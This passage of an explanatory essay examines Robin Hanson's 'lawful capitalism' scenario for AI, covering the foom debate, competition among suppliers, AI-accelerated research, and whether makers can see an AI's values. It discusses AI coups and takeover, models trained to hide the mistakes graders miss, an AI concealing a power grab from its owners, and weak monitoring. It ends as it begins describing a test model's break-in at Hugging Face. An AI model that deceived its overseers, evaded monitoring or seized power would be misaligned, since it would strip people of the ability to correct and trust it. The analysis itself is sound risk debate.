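# Lawful capitalism as a scenario for AI: many competing suppliers under law and market competition

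## What is the lawful capitalism scenario, and who proposed it?

Lawful capitalism is a scenario for artificial intelligence in which many organisations build AI systems and offer them to others, while the law and competition for customers keep those systems civil and useful. No single AI takes over the world, and no global authority has to supervise the technology. Suppliers sell AIs much as firms now sell cars or legal advice. Customers leave a supplier whose product misbehaves, and courts deal with the damage. The change may be very rapid, but it happens in many small steps, so people can watch what the systems do and correct them along the way.

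Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, proposed the lawful capitalism scenario in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, an essay published in the online magazine Quillette on 14 April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, had just called for a six-month moratorium on AI research, a call that, by Hanson's count, ten thousand people had signed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, had called in Time magazine for an indefinite worldwide shutdown. Hanson opposed both, preferring to deal with problems once people could see them concretely. He had made a similar argument in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), where he said it was the wrong time to put much effort into AI risk because people would know more later and the resources had other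 uses.

Hanson treats AIs as something between labourers and machines and applies ordinary economics to them. He argues that this can work even if AIs are very unlike people, because most economic theory describes the abstract agents of game theory, who always make the best possible move, rather than real people. This answers the worry that AIs will be too clever for economics. It is a weaker answer to the worry that nobody will know what AIs want, since a theory of incentives has to start from what the agent would hate to lose.

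### The argument in five premises

The most likely AI future, Hanson concludes, "looks like lawful capitalism, with mostly gradual (albeit rapid) change overall". Five premises carry the conclusion.

1. Progress is fast but not lumpy. Lumpy progress comes in a few large jumps. Hanson reads both human and biological history as mostly small steps, even during the Industrial Revolution and the computer age, when the steps came quickly.
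2. Many suppliers have similar ability. The best AI in any one area has many competitors about as good, so a customer who dislikes one can turn to another.
3. Makers and customers choose how AIs behave, and they notice mistakes. Today's AIs come mainly from large organisations, which test and monitor them in detail because testing is cheap and because a misbehaving product costs them damages and embarrassment.
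4. Those who make the mistakes mostly bear the cost. A badly behaved AI hurts the organisation that built it and the customers who use it, and both therefore have reason to look for trouble early.
5. Law covers the rest. Where a failure might hurt outsiders more than the organisations responsible, Hanson would extend liability law and perhaps require those organisations to carry enough insurance to pay.

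Hanson uses "gradual" to mean that each innovation is small compared with the whole economy, and he doesn't promise that people will have much time to adapt. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a critical reply, quotes a forecast from a post he wrote around the same time, which says the world economy will probably enter a transition some time in the next few centuries. The transition would last about a decade, after which the economy may double every few months or faster, compared with every fifteen years now. An economy that doubles every three months grows sixteenfold in a year.

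The rival scenario is called foom. In it, one AI system finds a way to improve itself, uses the improvement to find better ones, and goes from modest ability to far surpassing all others before they can respond. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about foom at length in 2008, and in 2023 Hanson still put its probability at much less than one percent. Foom would require an improvement that is very large, raises almost every ability at once, and is kept secret by a single project for a long time, and he considers each of these rare. The system would also have to become an agent with its own goals, and those goals would have to change radically without its owners noticing. His estimate depends a good deal on treating these conditions as independent. If a method of self-improvement would by its nature be both sudden and broad, two of the conditions would occur together, and the combination would be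 more likely than it looks.

If foom does not happen and suppliers stay roughly level, the world is multipolar, which Arnold and Dakara define in *Multipolar Scenarios* as a situation in which no single AI or agent takes over. The contrasting term is singleton, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses for a world with one decision-maker at the top that no rival can challenge. Bostrom (2006) writes in *What is a singleton?* that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral. He sees one advantage of a good singleton as its ability to solve coordination problems that many independent powers may be unable to solve.

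Hanson's premises about mistakes involve two more terms. An AI is misaligned when it pursues goals its makers and users did not want, like a robot vacuum cleaner that is told to keep the floor clear and throws out the children's toys. An externality is a harm to people who are neither the seller nor the buyer, like the noise of a bar for the family upstairs. The bar's owner and customers have no reason to turn the music down until a rule or a lawsuit gives them one. Hanson's fourth premise is, in effect, that misaligned AIs mostly harm their own sellers and buyers. His fifth concerns harm to third parties.

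On misalignment, Hanson writes that the values implicit in what an AI does are "roughly chosen" by the organisations that make it and the customers who use it. He says that ordinary behaviour reveals those values all the time, and that makers can test them in unusual situations. Readers immediately disagreed about this claim in the forum thread *Linkpost What Are Reasonable AI Fears by Robin Hanson 2023*. One agreed with Yudkowsky that current technology comes nowhere near choosing an AI's values, even roughly. Another pointed to GPT-4, which OpenAI released that spring and which behaved far more as its makers wished than the raw model reportedly had before training on human feedback. The same commenter allowed that the good behaviour might all be deception, but thought this unlikely. Neither comment settles much, because a system would be expected to behave well in use whether its makers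 had chosen its values well or it had merely learned what they like to see.

### What Hanson concedes

Hanson argues against a moratorium in the essay, but he also lists many things that could go wrong. Competition sometimes leads firms to cheat customers in ways the customers cannot see, or to hurt everyone a little, as with pollution. Hanson calls such cases rare but gives no figures. Militaries and police might build AIs into their weapons and surveillance, and inequality might grow. He generally answers that AI is not the root of these problems and may equally help the people trying to fix them.

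The worst failures Hanson expects in this scenario resemble military coups, or managers stealing from a firm's owners. In both, an agent turns delegated power against those who delegated it. Hanson adds that such events are bad but usually leave the rest of the world unaffected. That is true of an embezzled firm, but it holds for AI only as long as no single organisation is so large that its failure would affect everyone. His reassurance therefore depends on the premise that there are many similar suppliers.

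Hanson's most serious concession concerns jobs. He divides the world into the AIs themselves, the people who own AIs or the things AIs need (hardware, energy, patents, land), and everyone else. Almost everyone alive is in the last group. As AIs become more capable and valuable, wealth shifts away from that group, and if the shift is sudden, its members lose most of what they have, including the ability to earn a living wage. Without enough charity, he writes, most humans might starve. He thinks a sudden shift is likely enough to prepare for, though not the most likely course. He proposes insurance that would pay out if AI abruptly took most jobs, funded by a worldwide portfolio of the assets AIs need.

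Even slow, peaceful change might leave AIs richer than people. They may be more patient, more productive or better protected from theft. They may also collect agency rents, the extra gains an agent can take because those it works for cannot fully see what it does. People might then live comfortably but no longer run their civilisation.

The prominent economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted the essay's central paragraphs in a post titled *Robin Hanson on AI and existential risk*, with the comment "common sense throughout!" The post quoted the passage about lawful suppliers and watchful customers but not the paragraph about starvation.

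### Likely, lasting, good

The essay makes three separate claims: that lawful capitalism is the most likely way for AI to develop, that it would last once AIs are very capable, and that it would be good for people. Much of the disagreement over the essay comes from treating these as one claim.

Hanson's evidence is mostly about likelihood. Innovation has usually been incremental, and for at least a century most change has been lawful and peaceful. A critic can accept this and still expect disaster. In *Linkpost Robin Hanson Why Not Wait on AI Risk*, a discussion of another of his posts, one commenter points out that many people who don't expect progress to come in large jumps, including the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, still worry about AI coups. The commenter complains that Hanson never names the premise in their reasoning that he rejects. The complaint has some force, because smooth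 progress can still lead to a world where AIs do most of the important work, and we can infer little from that smoothness about who would hold power there.

Hanson does give a reason to expect lawful capitalism to last. He says economists explain why humans rarely break the law or seize each other's property more by the threat of punishment and social disapproval than by care for one another. This is his answer to people who say that AIs would lack the restraint that comes from such care. Anyone who joins a first violent grab must also fear becoming the target of a second, so even powerful organisations look for broad support and some assurance of peace afterwards. Hanson doesn't claim certainty, and he says such grabs remain possible with or without AI. His argument holds only if somebody can still punish the AIs, or if other AIs have their own reasons to do so.

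The scenario could last without being good for people. In the sudden job-loss case, wages would collapse and those who own nothing would depend on charity, even if owners kept their property, nobody stole or broke a contract, and the courts worked as designed. The slow version raises the question of whose good counts, which evidence about markets or courts will not resolve. Hanson describes AIs as our descendants. He notes, without sharing their alarm, that many critics would reject a world run by AIs even if the AIs had earned their position under the same rules that people live by now.

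### Drexler, Narayanan and Kapoor, and Bostrom

Eric Drexler describes a similar world from an engineering perspective. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, he observes that AI systems come out of research and development and that they perform tasks. Research and development is itself a set of tasks, so AI can automate it, and each improvement can help produce the next across many separate systems rather than inside one machine. He calls the end point Comprehensive AI Services: services for practically every task, including developing new services. In the workshop slides *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, he says that the "C" plays the role of the "G" in AGI, artificial general intelligence. Like Hanson, he expects many systems that compete and check one another, and he also expects ample risks, including addictive products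 and bad actors with better tools. Hanson says it hardly matters to his analysis when AIs turn from tools into conscious agents, but much of Drexler's case for safety depends on most AI work staying in bounded services, with agents as one product among others. This reliance is a weak point, because an owner who wants more money has an obvious use for an agent told to earn it. In a later post on the report, Drexler judged that his own abstract model fitted reality "quite well", although language models had developed very differently from anything he had anticipated.

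The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer the least dramatic of the three pictures in *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI with electricity. Methods may improve quickly, but useful products take longer, and reorganising firms takes longest of all. Electric dynamos were in use for nearly forty years before their effect appeared in productivity statistics. Like Hanson, they expect market forces to do most to keep people in control, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business, and they think regulation should reinforce this. They also want powerful AI in many hands, since reliance on a few suppliers creates single points of failure. Hanson calls hidden harms rare, but Narayanan and Kapoor describe races to the bottom on safety as extremely common in industrial history, with examples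 including meatpacking, steamboats and early aviation. They say those races ended when regulation made companies pay for the harm. They also expect AI to remain a tool and human labour to keep its value, and they decline to guess what comes after the world they describe, whereas Hanson is ready to discuss AIs that own property and outgrow us. They do not cover military AI. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, attributes the essay's continuing popularity mainly to people wishing it were true, which may be so but does not show that the essay is wrong.

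In the eleventh chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom works out what follows if no singleton forms. *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group summary of the chapter's first part, names Hanson as perhaps the most vocal advocate of the view that such multipolar outcomes are more likely. Bostrom assumes that cheap substitutes for human workers are introduced rapidly, under light regulation and strong property rights. Wages then fall to about the cost of the substitutes, which may be less than a human needs to live. Total income is large, but all of it goes to capital, which includes the AIs, so people who own no capital rely on charity or redistribution. AIs also reproduce much faster than people. If every new AI may draw on a common pool of resources, their numbers grow until the resources run short. Societies could avoid this by requiring each parent AI to endow its own offspring. Hanson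 reasons similarly and also predicts AI wages near subsistence, though he expects that humans who own other assets can do well. The two differ more sharply over how long the arrangement lasts. Bostrom thinks a multipolar world may be temporary. According to the Productivity Readers blog's notes on *Superintelligence* (2020), he envisages a second technological transition, large enough to give one of several superintelligent systems a decisive advantage. He also considers that the competing powers might unite peacefully by treaty to avoid wars and arms races.

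## Will there be many suppliers of similar ability?

Hanson wants rival suppliers to limit how much AIs take for themselves, as well as to keep prices low. In *AI Risk Again*, a blog post from early 2023, he compares future AI ventures with today's organisations, whose leaders already take something for themselves at the expense of owners and customers. Competition between organisations keeps the amount tolerable. Hanson thinks people could live well even if AIs took two or four times as much. He also thinks the occasional coup inside a venture would be bearable, so long as each venture was only a small part of the world.

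In his Quillette essay, he again relies on competition when discussing persuasion. He says teams of advertisers and game designers have long outmatched any individual they try to influence. In his view, people are protected, if at all, by hearing many competing persuaders and trusting other teams to advise them. He expects the same arrangement to work with AIs.

All of this fails if one supplier pulls far ahead, even if a hundred weaker ones stay in business. Unhappy customers could switch only to something much worse. The advisers would have weaker AIs than the persuaders. A coup inside the leading firm would seize control of a large part of the economy. With two equal suppliers, customers could switch, but the failure of either would hit half the market. The premise therefore depends on both how many suppliers there are and how close they are in ability, and Hanson doesn't put a number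 on either.

### The 2008 debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on Overcoming Bias, the blog they then shared, about whether one AI could outpace everyone else. Most of that exchange took place in late 2008. They also held a live debate at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011, according to *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, an online guide to the exchange.

Yudkowsky (2008) set out the core of his case in *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, a few months before the main exchange. He treats intelligence as the power to hit small targets in a large space of possibilities. A designer can reliably arrange a car's parts into something that travels, which a random arrangement would almost never do. Evolution also hits such targets, but slowly. He argues that evolution and human intelligence have both stayed almost unchanged while their products improved. Evolution produced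 cats, which are far more complicated than mutation and selection, but cats did not change how evolution works. Scientists build on one another's discoveries, but they do it with the same brain that the first farmers had. In his account, only a few changes, such as sexual reproduction and science, improved the design process itself, and each began a new epoch even though it was small.

An AI that could rewrite its own source code, including the parts that do the rewriting, would have no part that stays fixed. A weak AI would get nowhere with this, just as a chimpanzee would if told to redesign its brain. But past some level of skill, each improvement would make the AI better at finding the next. One objection is that each further gain might take exponentially more effort. Yudkowsky answers that evolution applied roughly constant pressure to our ancestors and does not seem to have needed exponentially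 more time for each step. He concludes that a self-improving AI need not be limited to an economy that doubles every month, or cooperate with large societies of equals. He admits that all this is reasoning by analogy, which can support qualitative predictions at best.

Hanson's reply, *Eliezer's Meta-level Determinism*, carries the same date. He complained that Yudkowsky was relying on a new and untested theory, while he himself used long-established social science about innovation. He also pointed out that Yudkowsky had explained why overall growth might be very fast, but not yet how unequal the transition would be.

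For lawful capitalism, inequality between suppliers matters more than the growth rate. If fifty suppliers learned to build self-improving AI within weeks of one another, growth might be explosive and the market still competitive. Yudkowsky denies this in his remark about societies of equals, but in the same sentence he sets it aside as a separate topic. Hanson had the older revolutions in mind. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes Hanson's picture as a chain from gears to steam engines to railways, with various people inventing and improving each link.

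In a passage from *The Age of Em* that the writer Luke Muehlhauser quotes, Hanson says the scenario of a lone self-improving AI looks suspiciously like a super-villain comic book plot. One of his arguments is that high-level architecture had mattered only modestly for performance in sixty years of AI research, which leaves little room for a brilliant new design to make a large difference.

Large language models don't fit neatly with either Yudkowsky's or Hanson's account. Fairly simple networks acquired a wide range of abilities from more data and computing power, without rewriting themselves as in Yudkowsky's description. But Hanson had told AI Impacts in 2019 that the key to intelligence is having many tools that are not fully general, and a single network that writes both poems and computer programs doesn't fit that view well. The method does support Hanson's view that suppliers will have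 similar abilities, because rivals can copy it if they can pay for the chips.

### Are small steps enough?

In the AI Impacts interview, Hanson argues against lumpy progress, using citations to measure how much each research paper contributed. He says the most cited papers account for a relatively small fraction of all citations, and that this is true in every field. He also recalls a record of the best locomotive at each date since about 1800. It isn't perfectly smooth, but the biggest jumps in speed or energy efficiency make up little of the total improvement. He says big ideas usually need many small matching ones before they work, which spreads out their effect. He accepts that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, was a lump, but says it was no larger than others in seventy years of computing.

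Citations measure what other researchers found useful, so they are weak evidence about jumps in what a machine can do. The locomotives are better evidence because speed measures performance directly. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* raises a harder problem by comparing the present to a pile of uranium close to a chain reaction. If someone adds uranium in equal small amounts, little happens for a long time. But once each fission causes more than one further fission on average, the reaction grows by itself, so one more small addition can cause a disaster. If AI has a threshold like this, the record before it would look as smooth as Hanson says it does.

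Hanson replied in the comments that his critic offered no other basis for estimating rates of change and appealed only to uncertainty. He has a point, because the uranium example shows that small steps can end in a sudden change but gives no reason to think that AI has such a threshold, or that one would lie at any particular level of ability.

The human brain is the obvious test case for whether one AI project could pull far ahead of its rivals. Hanson told AI Impacts that evidence of important architectural differences between human and other primate brains would influence him, but he read the literature as pointing to several modest improvements. Yudkowsky has argued that most of the differences between humans and chimpanzees are almost certainly algorithmic. A commenter on *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* cites two books against this. Joseph Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success* traces human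 uniqueness mainly to better transmission of knowledge. Suzana Herculano-Houzel's *The Human Advantage* argues that large primates already have nearly the largest brains they can feed, since they need more than eight hours a day to find enough calories. On this reading, humans got ahead by sharing knowledge, which makes them a poor model for a secretive project racing ahead alone. But thousands of copies of one AI could share knowledge inside a single firm.

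### How many unlikely things does it take?

Hanson reached his estimate of much less than one percent by combining several conditions that would all have to hold. *AI Risk Again* adds a condition that the Quillette essay leaves out, which is that the growing AI would have to be extremely good at managing its own enormous internal coordination problems, the kind that hamper large firms. Hanson also finds no precedent. He allows that the human, farming and industrial revolutions may each have come from a single innovation, but says those were the three biggest innovations in history. Even then, large parts of the world grew together, and no tiny part exterminated the rest.

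*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* answers that a superintelligent AI's difficulty in coordinating itself would be small compared with its powers. This comes close to assuming the conclusion. A better answer is that the comparison with firms is loose, because employees have aims of their own, while training adjusts every part of a network towards one objective.

Other critics disputed the list of conditions itself. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Linkpost What Are Reasonable AI Fears* (2023) objected that sudden advances and broad advances are "quite correlated". A commenter on the LessWrong thread of the same name argued that a radical change in the AI's goals as it grows is not a necessary condition, because the goals may have been wrong before it started growing. The same commenter doubted that agents are unlikely, since anyone can make one by calling a language model repeatedly.

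Such amendments change the result a good deal. Suppose there are six conditions: the advance is sudden, it is broad, it stays secret, the AI is an agent, the AI's goals change, and its owners fail to notice. If each has an arbitrary 40 percent chance and they are independent, the chance of all six is about 0.4 percent. Removing the change of goals and treating sudden and broad as a single condition raises the chance to about 2.6 percent, about six times as much.

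Much of the list, however, is irrelevant to whether suppliers will have similar ability. Agency, changed goals and inattentive owners matter to whether an AI will kill everyone, but a supplier could end competition with an obedient tool. It would need an advance that was large enough, covered enough of the market, and could not be copied by rivals for some time. Hanson's figure is therefore not an estimate of the chance that one supplier will dominate, and someone who finds foom absurd may still doubt that competitors will stay similarly able.

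### Few firms or many?

A supplier can also pull ahead by getting bigger. *AI and the Economy* (Zeytoon-Nejad, 2026) describes several features of AI that help large firms. A model is expensive to develop but cheap to copy. The same model can serve millions of users, and their use produces data and feedback that improve it. Suppose that training costs a billion dollars and running the model costs one cent per task. A supplier that sells ten billion tasks breaks even at 11 cents each, while one that sells a billion has to charge $1.01 to break even.

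Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Monoliths*, point to scarce training data and competition for talent as well. They also blame users' habit of gravitating to one general-purpose assistant, which keeps them from finding the specialised model that would have served them better. Several of these researchers work for Martian, which sells software for routing requests among models, so they have a commercial interest in the remedy they propose.

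The limited supply of advanced chips also makes it harder for many AI suppliers to have similar ability. Few companies can design or manufacture these chips, and in a shortage the AI supplier with more money or better contracts gets more of them. A dozen AI suppliers that depend on the same chipmaker also share a weakness that the number of suppliers doesn't show. Distribution favors established companies too, because a company that already provides a customer's phone or office software can put its own AI in front of people who will never compare it with another.

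Other software markets suggest that AI might end up with only a few major suppliers. A commenter on *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* counts three to five major operating-system kernels, browser engines, search engines and databases. The commenter thinks one AI will probably take more than 40 percent of the market, with a real chance that it takes over 80 percent. The difference matters for Hanson's argument because customers would still have alternatives to a leader with 40 percent, whereas the failure of one with 80 percent would affect nearly everyone. A leader that large would also have most of the money for developing the next model.

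Leaks of knowledge, by contrast, help rivals catch up. Researchers publish, talk and change employers, bringing knowledge of what worked and what failed at their last firm. Once a model is on sale, rivals can study it and train their own models on its answers. Open-weight models help rivals most, because anyone can download the trained network, then run and adapt it without having paid for the training. Quirke and colleagues mention thousands of specialised models on platforms such as Hugging Face, where developers share them, but that figure doesn't show how many firms can train a frontier model from scratch.

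Leaks are also a problem for Hanson's argument. If rivals can quickly offer the same thing, they will bid the price down towards the cost of running the model, which is one cent in the example above, and nobody will recover the billion dollars. Some suppliers will then leave unless investors keep funding them or their products, though similar in ability, differ enough for each supplier to charge more than the running cost.

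### How crowded is the frontier?

*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) uses theory and statistics to examine whether AI developers are becoming alike in that way. In the theory, each developer divides its spending among abilities such as coding and mathematics and tries to win as many head-to-head comparisons as it can for the money. Developers tend to end up with similar models if they turn spending into ability in similar ways, and with different models if they have lasting advantages in different abilities. However, the paper also constructs a case in which two very different developers converge.

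Raman and colleagues use a formula to describe how trailing developers catch up. Let g be a developer's gap to the best model in one category. Under certain conditions, the developer gains at least βg in each period, where β is a fixed fraction. If the best model gains m in the same period, the new gap is at most (1 − β)g + m, and over time the gap settles at no more than m/β. If β is a quarter and the best model gains 10 points a period, that limit is 40 points. If the best model gains only 2 points a period, the limit is 8. Raman and colleagues assume diminishing returns, so m shrinks towards zero and the gap closes. They also assume that a trailing developer keeps enough capacity to improve. If the best model's progress sped up instead, the same formula would allow wider gaps.

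Raman and colleagues use data from LM Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers and the votes produce ratings like those of chess players. The data cover 422 models from 59 organisations. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leading model and the tenth-ranked one fell by 53 percent, the gap to the twentieth by 61 percent, and the gap to the fiftieth by 66 percent. A few developers releasing many models each could produce this result, so they also counted developers. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader rose 2.4 times. On the usual scale, voters prefer a model with a 100-point lead about 64 percent of the time.

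Developers improved most in the categories where they were furthest behind. A gap that was 10 points larger was associated with 4.8 points more improvement at the next release, and the relationship was positive for ten of the twelve developers with enough releases to test. The models still differed. Anthropic's stayed relatively weak in the English category throughout and Cohere's stayed relatively strong in creative writing, although specialisation in general weakened later in the period. These are roughly the conditions in which many suppliers could survive. Raman and colleagues caution that a difference in ratings may not mean much to users, and that they have not shown that leaderboards caused any of this.

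Customers spread their business more widely too. On OpenRouter, a service through which people can send requests to many suppliers' models, the effective number of developers used rose 2.7 times between January 2025 and August 2026. The effective number is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of the developers' shares of use. Four developers with equal shares count as four, while one with 70 percent and three with 10 percent each count as about 1.9. But OpenRouter is made for switching between suppliers, so its users probably spread their business more than a typical company does.

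Votes between two answers are also a poor measure of ability on the most difficult work. When both models handle an everyday question well, the voter can't tell which would do better on a harder one. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes a newsletter on AI research, describes a harder test. An AI had to estimate the physical properties of a material sample using a simulator that might have errors it hadn't been told about. When the simulator was missing real physics, only OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable at their default settings. The Claude 5.5 models recovered only at their highest reasoning setting, and older and open-weight models did not recover.

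That is a single test, and an Anthropic founder chose to report it, but it is consistent with the Arena data. Dozens of models may be similar enough in ability for drafting a letter while only two suppliers have models that can do the hardest scientific work. Hanson's premise that the best AIs in each area have many similarly able competitors could be true in most areas but false in the one that matters for building the next model.

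### Models that customers cannot buy

Arena ratings and OpenRouter traffic do not cover models that their makers keep in-house. A supplier may withhold its strongest model or sell it only to selected customers. It might do so out of caution if the model is good at breaking into computer networks. It might also have a commercial reason when chips are scarce, since chips that serve customers cannot be used for research.

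Hanson's argument depends on customers being able to buy the best AIs and compare them. If a supplier's unreleased model is six months ahead of the one it sells, a rival that matches the product on sale looks level but is six months behind. Restricted sales also let the supplier, rather than the customer, decide who uses the best model. A bank without access has to compete against a bank that has it, and can't get access by offering to pay more. Rival suppliers also can't train on the answers of a model they can't use.

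A firm that keeps its AI for its own use because that earns more than selling it has no customers to lose, so it avoids the pressure Hanson counts on. But the firm would have to be very sure of its lead, because an unsold model brings in no sales revenue to pay for its training, and a competitor that releases something nearly as good will take the customers. As long as several suppliers are close in ability, each has a strong reason to sell soon. For the same reason, a supplier that pauses on its own for safety loses some ground to its competitors. The incentive to sell weakens as a supplier's lead grows, so restricted release is more dangerous to the scenario once one supplier has begun to pull ahead.

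### When AI does the research

Of all the uses of AI, building better AI is the most likely to end parity among suppliers. Yudkowsky imagined one program rewriting its own code. A company could get a similar effect more gradually if its models did more and more of the work of designing, running and interpreting the experiments behind the next model. In *AI Risk Again*, Hanson doubted that language models would get this far soon. He wrote that even a model that equalled human performance could not foom unless it was highly competent at designing and testing new architectures, and that even this would not guarantee it. His argument is a good answer to foom, but a weaker one to the possibility that a company merely speeds up its research and keeps the speed-up to itself.

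Suppose two suppliers each gain 15 points a year on an index of ability, and the rival is four months, or 5 points, behind the leader. If AI then doubles the speed of only the leader's research, the leader gains 30 points over the next year while the rival gains 15. The gap grows to 20 points, which would take the rival 16 months to cover at its own pace.

Suppose instead that the rival gets the same speed-up four months after the leader. During those months the leader gains 10 points and the rival 5, so the gap grows from 5 points to 10. From then on both gain 30 points a year. At that pace 10 points takes four months, so the rival is still four months behind, as it was at the start.

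The second case holds more generally. If the speed of a supplier's research depends only on how good its own AI is, a rival on the same path stays the same number of months behind, however fast progress becomes. But as research speeds up, each month of lag means a larger gap in ability. After two further doublings of speed, a four-month lag would mean a gap of 40 points. Hanson's own forecast implies the same. In an economy that doubles every three months, a supplier that grew at the general pace but ran four months late would be only about 40 percent of the leader's size. Customers could still switch to it, but "similarly able" would no longer describe it well.

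The share of research that a supplier's AI performs differs from the resulting speed-up, which is limited by the remaining work. Suppose AI does a quarter of the work instantly and the rest takes as long as before. A 100-day project then takes 75 days, so research runs a third faster. AI would have to do half the work instantly to double the speed, and 80 percent to make research five times as fast. Real gains would be smaller, because experiments take time to run and somebody has to check the results. Automation might also produce far more good ideas than there are chips to test them. In that case the advantage would go to the supplier with the most chips, which might not be the first to automate.

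The rival's position depends mostly on how long the leader can keep the speed-up to itself. In the example, every two months of exclusive use add one month to the lag that remains once the rival has caught up in speed. If the method leaks after four months, the rival ends up four months behind, as before. If it leaks after a year, the rival ends up eight months behind, and if it leaks after two years, 14 months behind, with a gap of 35 points, seven times the original. In the past, such periods have been short because employees talked and papers were published. An AI that did the research could not be hired away by a rival, and if the supplier never sold the AI, rivals would have much less to copy.

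## Can suppliers and customers see and choose how their AIs behave?

Hanson relies on customers as well as suppliers to notice misbehaviour, but customers can't observe an AI that never leaves the company that built it. His claim that suppliers and customers "roughly" choose an AI's values assumes that everyday use and tests in unusual situations will reveal any mistakes. In Quillette he accepts that AIs may act strangely in new circumstances and deceive people when they can get away with it. He answers that humans may do the same, and that organisations already deal with this by testing for deception and monitoring more closely when circumstances change fast.

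### Firms as superintelligences

Hanson also addresses what happens if suppliers choose badly. He regards large organisations as superintelligences that people already live with. No individual could design and build an airliner, and no shareholder or voter understands everything an aircraft company or a defence ministry does. Even so, outsiders keep these organisations tolerable. Shareholders replace boards, voters replace governments, customers leave, and courts hear complaints against organisations and their managers. Other organisations can shun one that breaks informal rules, or leave it out of their political alliances. No firm, city or nation has destroyed the world so far, and small organisations survive beside much larger ones.

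None of these controls requires outsiders to approve an organisation's every action or to know its motives. If the analogy holds, a very rough ability to see and choose how AIs behave could be enough. Owners would need to understand their AIs well enough to avoid lawsuits and lost sales, and everyone else could leave the internal management to the owners. Hanson adds that people learn to control things by handling them, so someone in the year 1500 could have done little to prepare for controlling a twentieth-century corporation.

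In *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, Liron Shapira grants that large organisations are superintelligent in some sense, but he expects AIs to become more intelligent than a hundred copies of the mathematician John von Neumann, all thinking a hundred times faster than he did. He thinks we can learn little about managing such AIs from our success in managing groups of people. He also rejects the comparison with 1500, because nobody then was a decade or two away from building something that could kill everyone if the controls failed. Shapira recognises that Hanson doubts these premises, so their disagreement on this point is about how far and how fast AI will improve.

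The analogy has another weakness, even for AIs no cleverer than a firm. Owners and courts depend on organisations being made up of people more than Hanson's account suggests. An accountant whose boss tells him to hide a loss may refuse, resign or call the police, because he has a conscience and could go to prison. A firm that wants to do something outrageous has to find enough willing employees and keep them quiet afterwards. A thousand copies of one AI might all share the same fault and act on it over a weekend. Outsiders could still sue the owner or take their business elsewhere, but they would no longer have employees to tip them off.

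### What training selects for

Developers shape an AI's values indirectly, by choosing its training examples and how its behaviour is scored. They first train a network to predict text. People or automatic graders then score what it does, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Many different dispositions could earn the same scores. For example, a model that reports its mistakes honestly will get the same marks as one that reports only the mistakes its graders would catch. Nobody can yet reliably tell from the network itself which disposition training has produced.

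A better objection to Hanson is that makers choose how their AIs behave in the situations they thought to score, and hope that this behaviour carries over to the rest. Some of his critics conclude that makers are not choosing values at all, but that overstates the problem, since the products on sale mostly do what their makers intended.

Hanson expects people to design AIs that think and act roughly like humans, because the AIs will have to fit into jobs and social roles that humans shaped. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, examined this reasoning in January 2024 and found it "under-argued". He thinks Hanson moves too quickly from the claim that training will fit AIs into the human economy to the claim that their values will resemble human ones. This objection seems right, since an employee can do a job well for thirty years purely for the salary, and his employer may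 never learn what he would do if he no longer needed the money. Carlsmith also doubts that legal incentives would still bind AIs that held most of the hard power.

Carlsmith takes another part of Hanson's case more seriously. Human values have changed a great deal over the centuries, and Hanson thinks this happened mostly through competition and accident rather than careful reasoning. They would keep changing without AI, and our distant descendants might have values as alien to us as any machine's. By that standard, a maker who roughly chooses an AI's values has more say than most generations have had over the people who came after them. Carlsmith replies that someone who cares about the future should then want more control over it, though he admits he is somewhat uncomfortable with controlling future people's values.

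Another objection is that roughly right values will not be good enough in a very capable system. Suppose a company trains an AI to cut delivery times, and its scoring gives slightly too little weight to road safety. A weak planner finds much the same routes as a human dispatcher, so the error barely shows. A strong planner searches through far more plans, including some that save ten minutes by sending vans past schools at speed, and the error makes those score highest. Nate Soares, an AI alignment researcher, predicts a more abrupt failure, which he calls the sharp left turn. He expects that as a system becomes very able in areas far from its training, its abilities will carry over but its good behaviour will not. If either version is right, Hanson's practice of correcting mistakes as they appear would work well for years and then fail.

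### Would the owners notice?

In the comments on *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, someone on Hanson's side pointed out that an AI becomes superintelligent only at the end of the scenario, so its superintelligence can't explain why its owners missed the earlier growth. A critic answered that ordinary incompetence would explain it, because developers had no good way to measure a model's dangerous qualities and no automatic cut-outs to stop a training run. Even if a cut-out existed and tripped, managers might look at the model, see nothing wrong and carry on. The critic added that companies don't rigorously test even ordinary software outside a few fields such as chip design, medicine and aerospace.

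Hanson's side replied that almost every business tracks its revenue closely and would soon find out why customers were leaving. The critic thought this a poor way to detect faults, because firms struggle to trace lost sales to a particular fault, and customers find it expensive to switch and tolerate faults for the sake of other features. An AI that was planning to seize power would also have no reason to annoy customers first.

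Since that exchange in March 2023, several companies have had to find out what their AIs did without close monitoring.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. One test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which an AI must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden string of characters. OpenAI had relaxed the models' usual safeguards to find out the most they could do, and had cut off their direct access to the internet. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release caused most of the trouble, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now on sale, played a smaller part.

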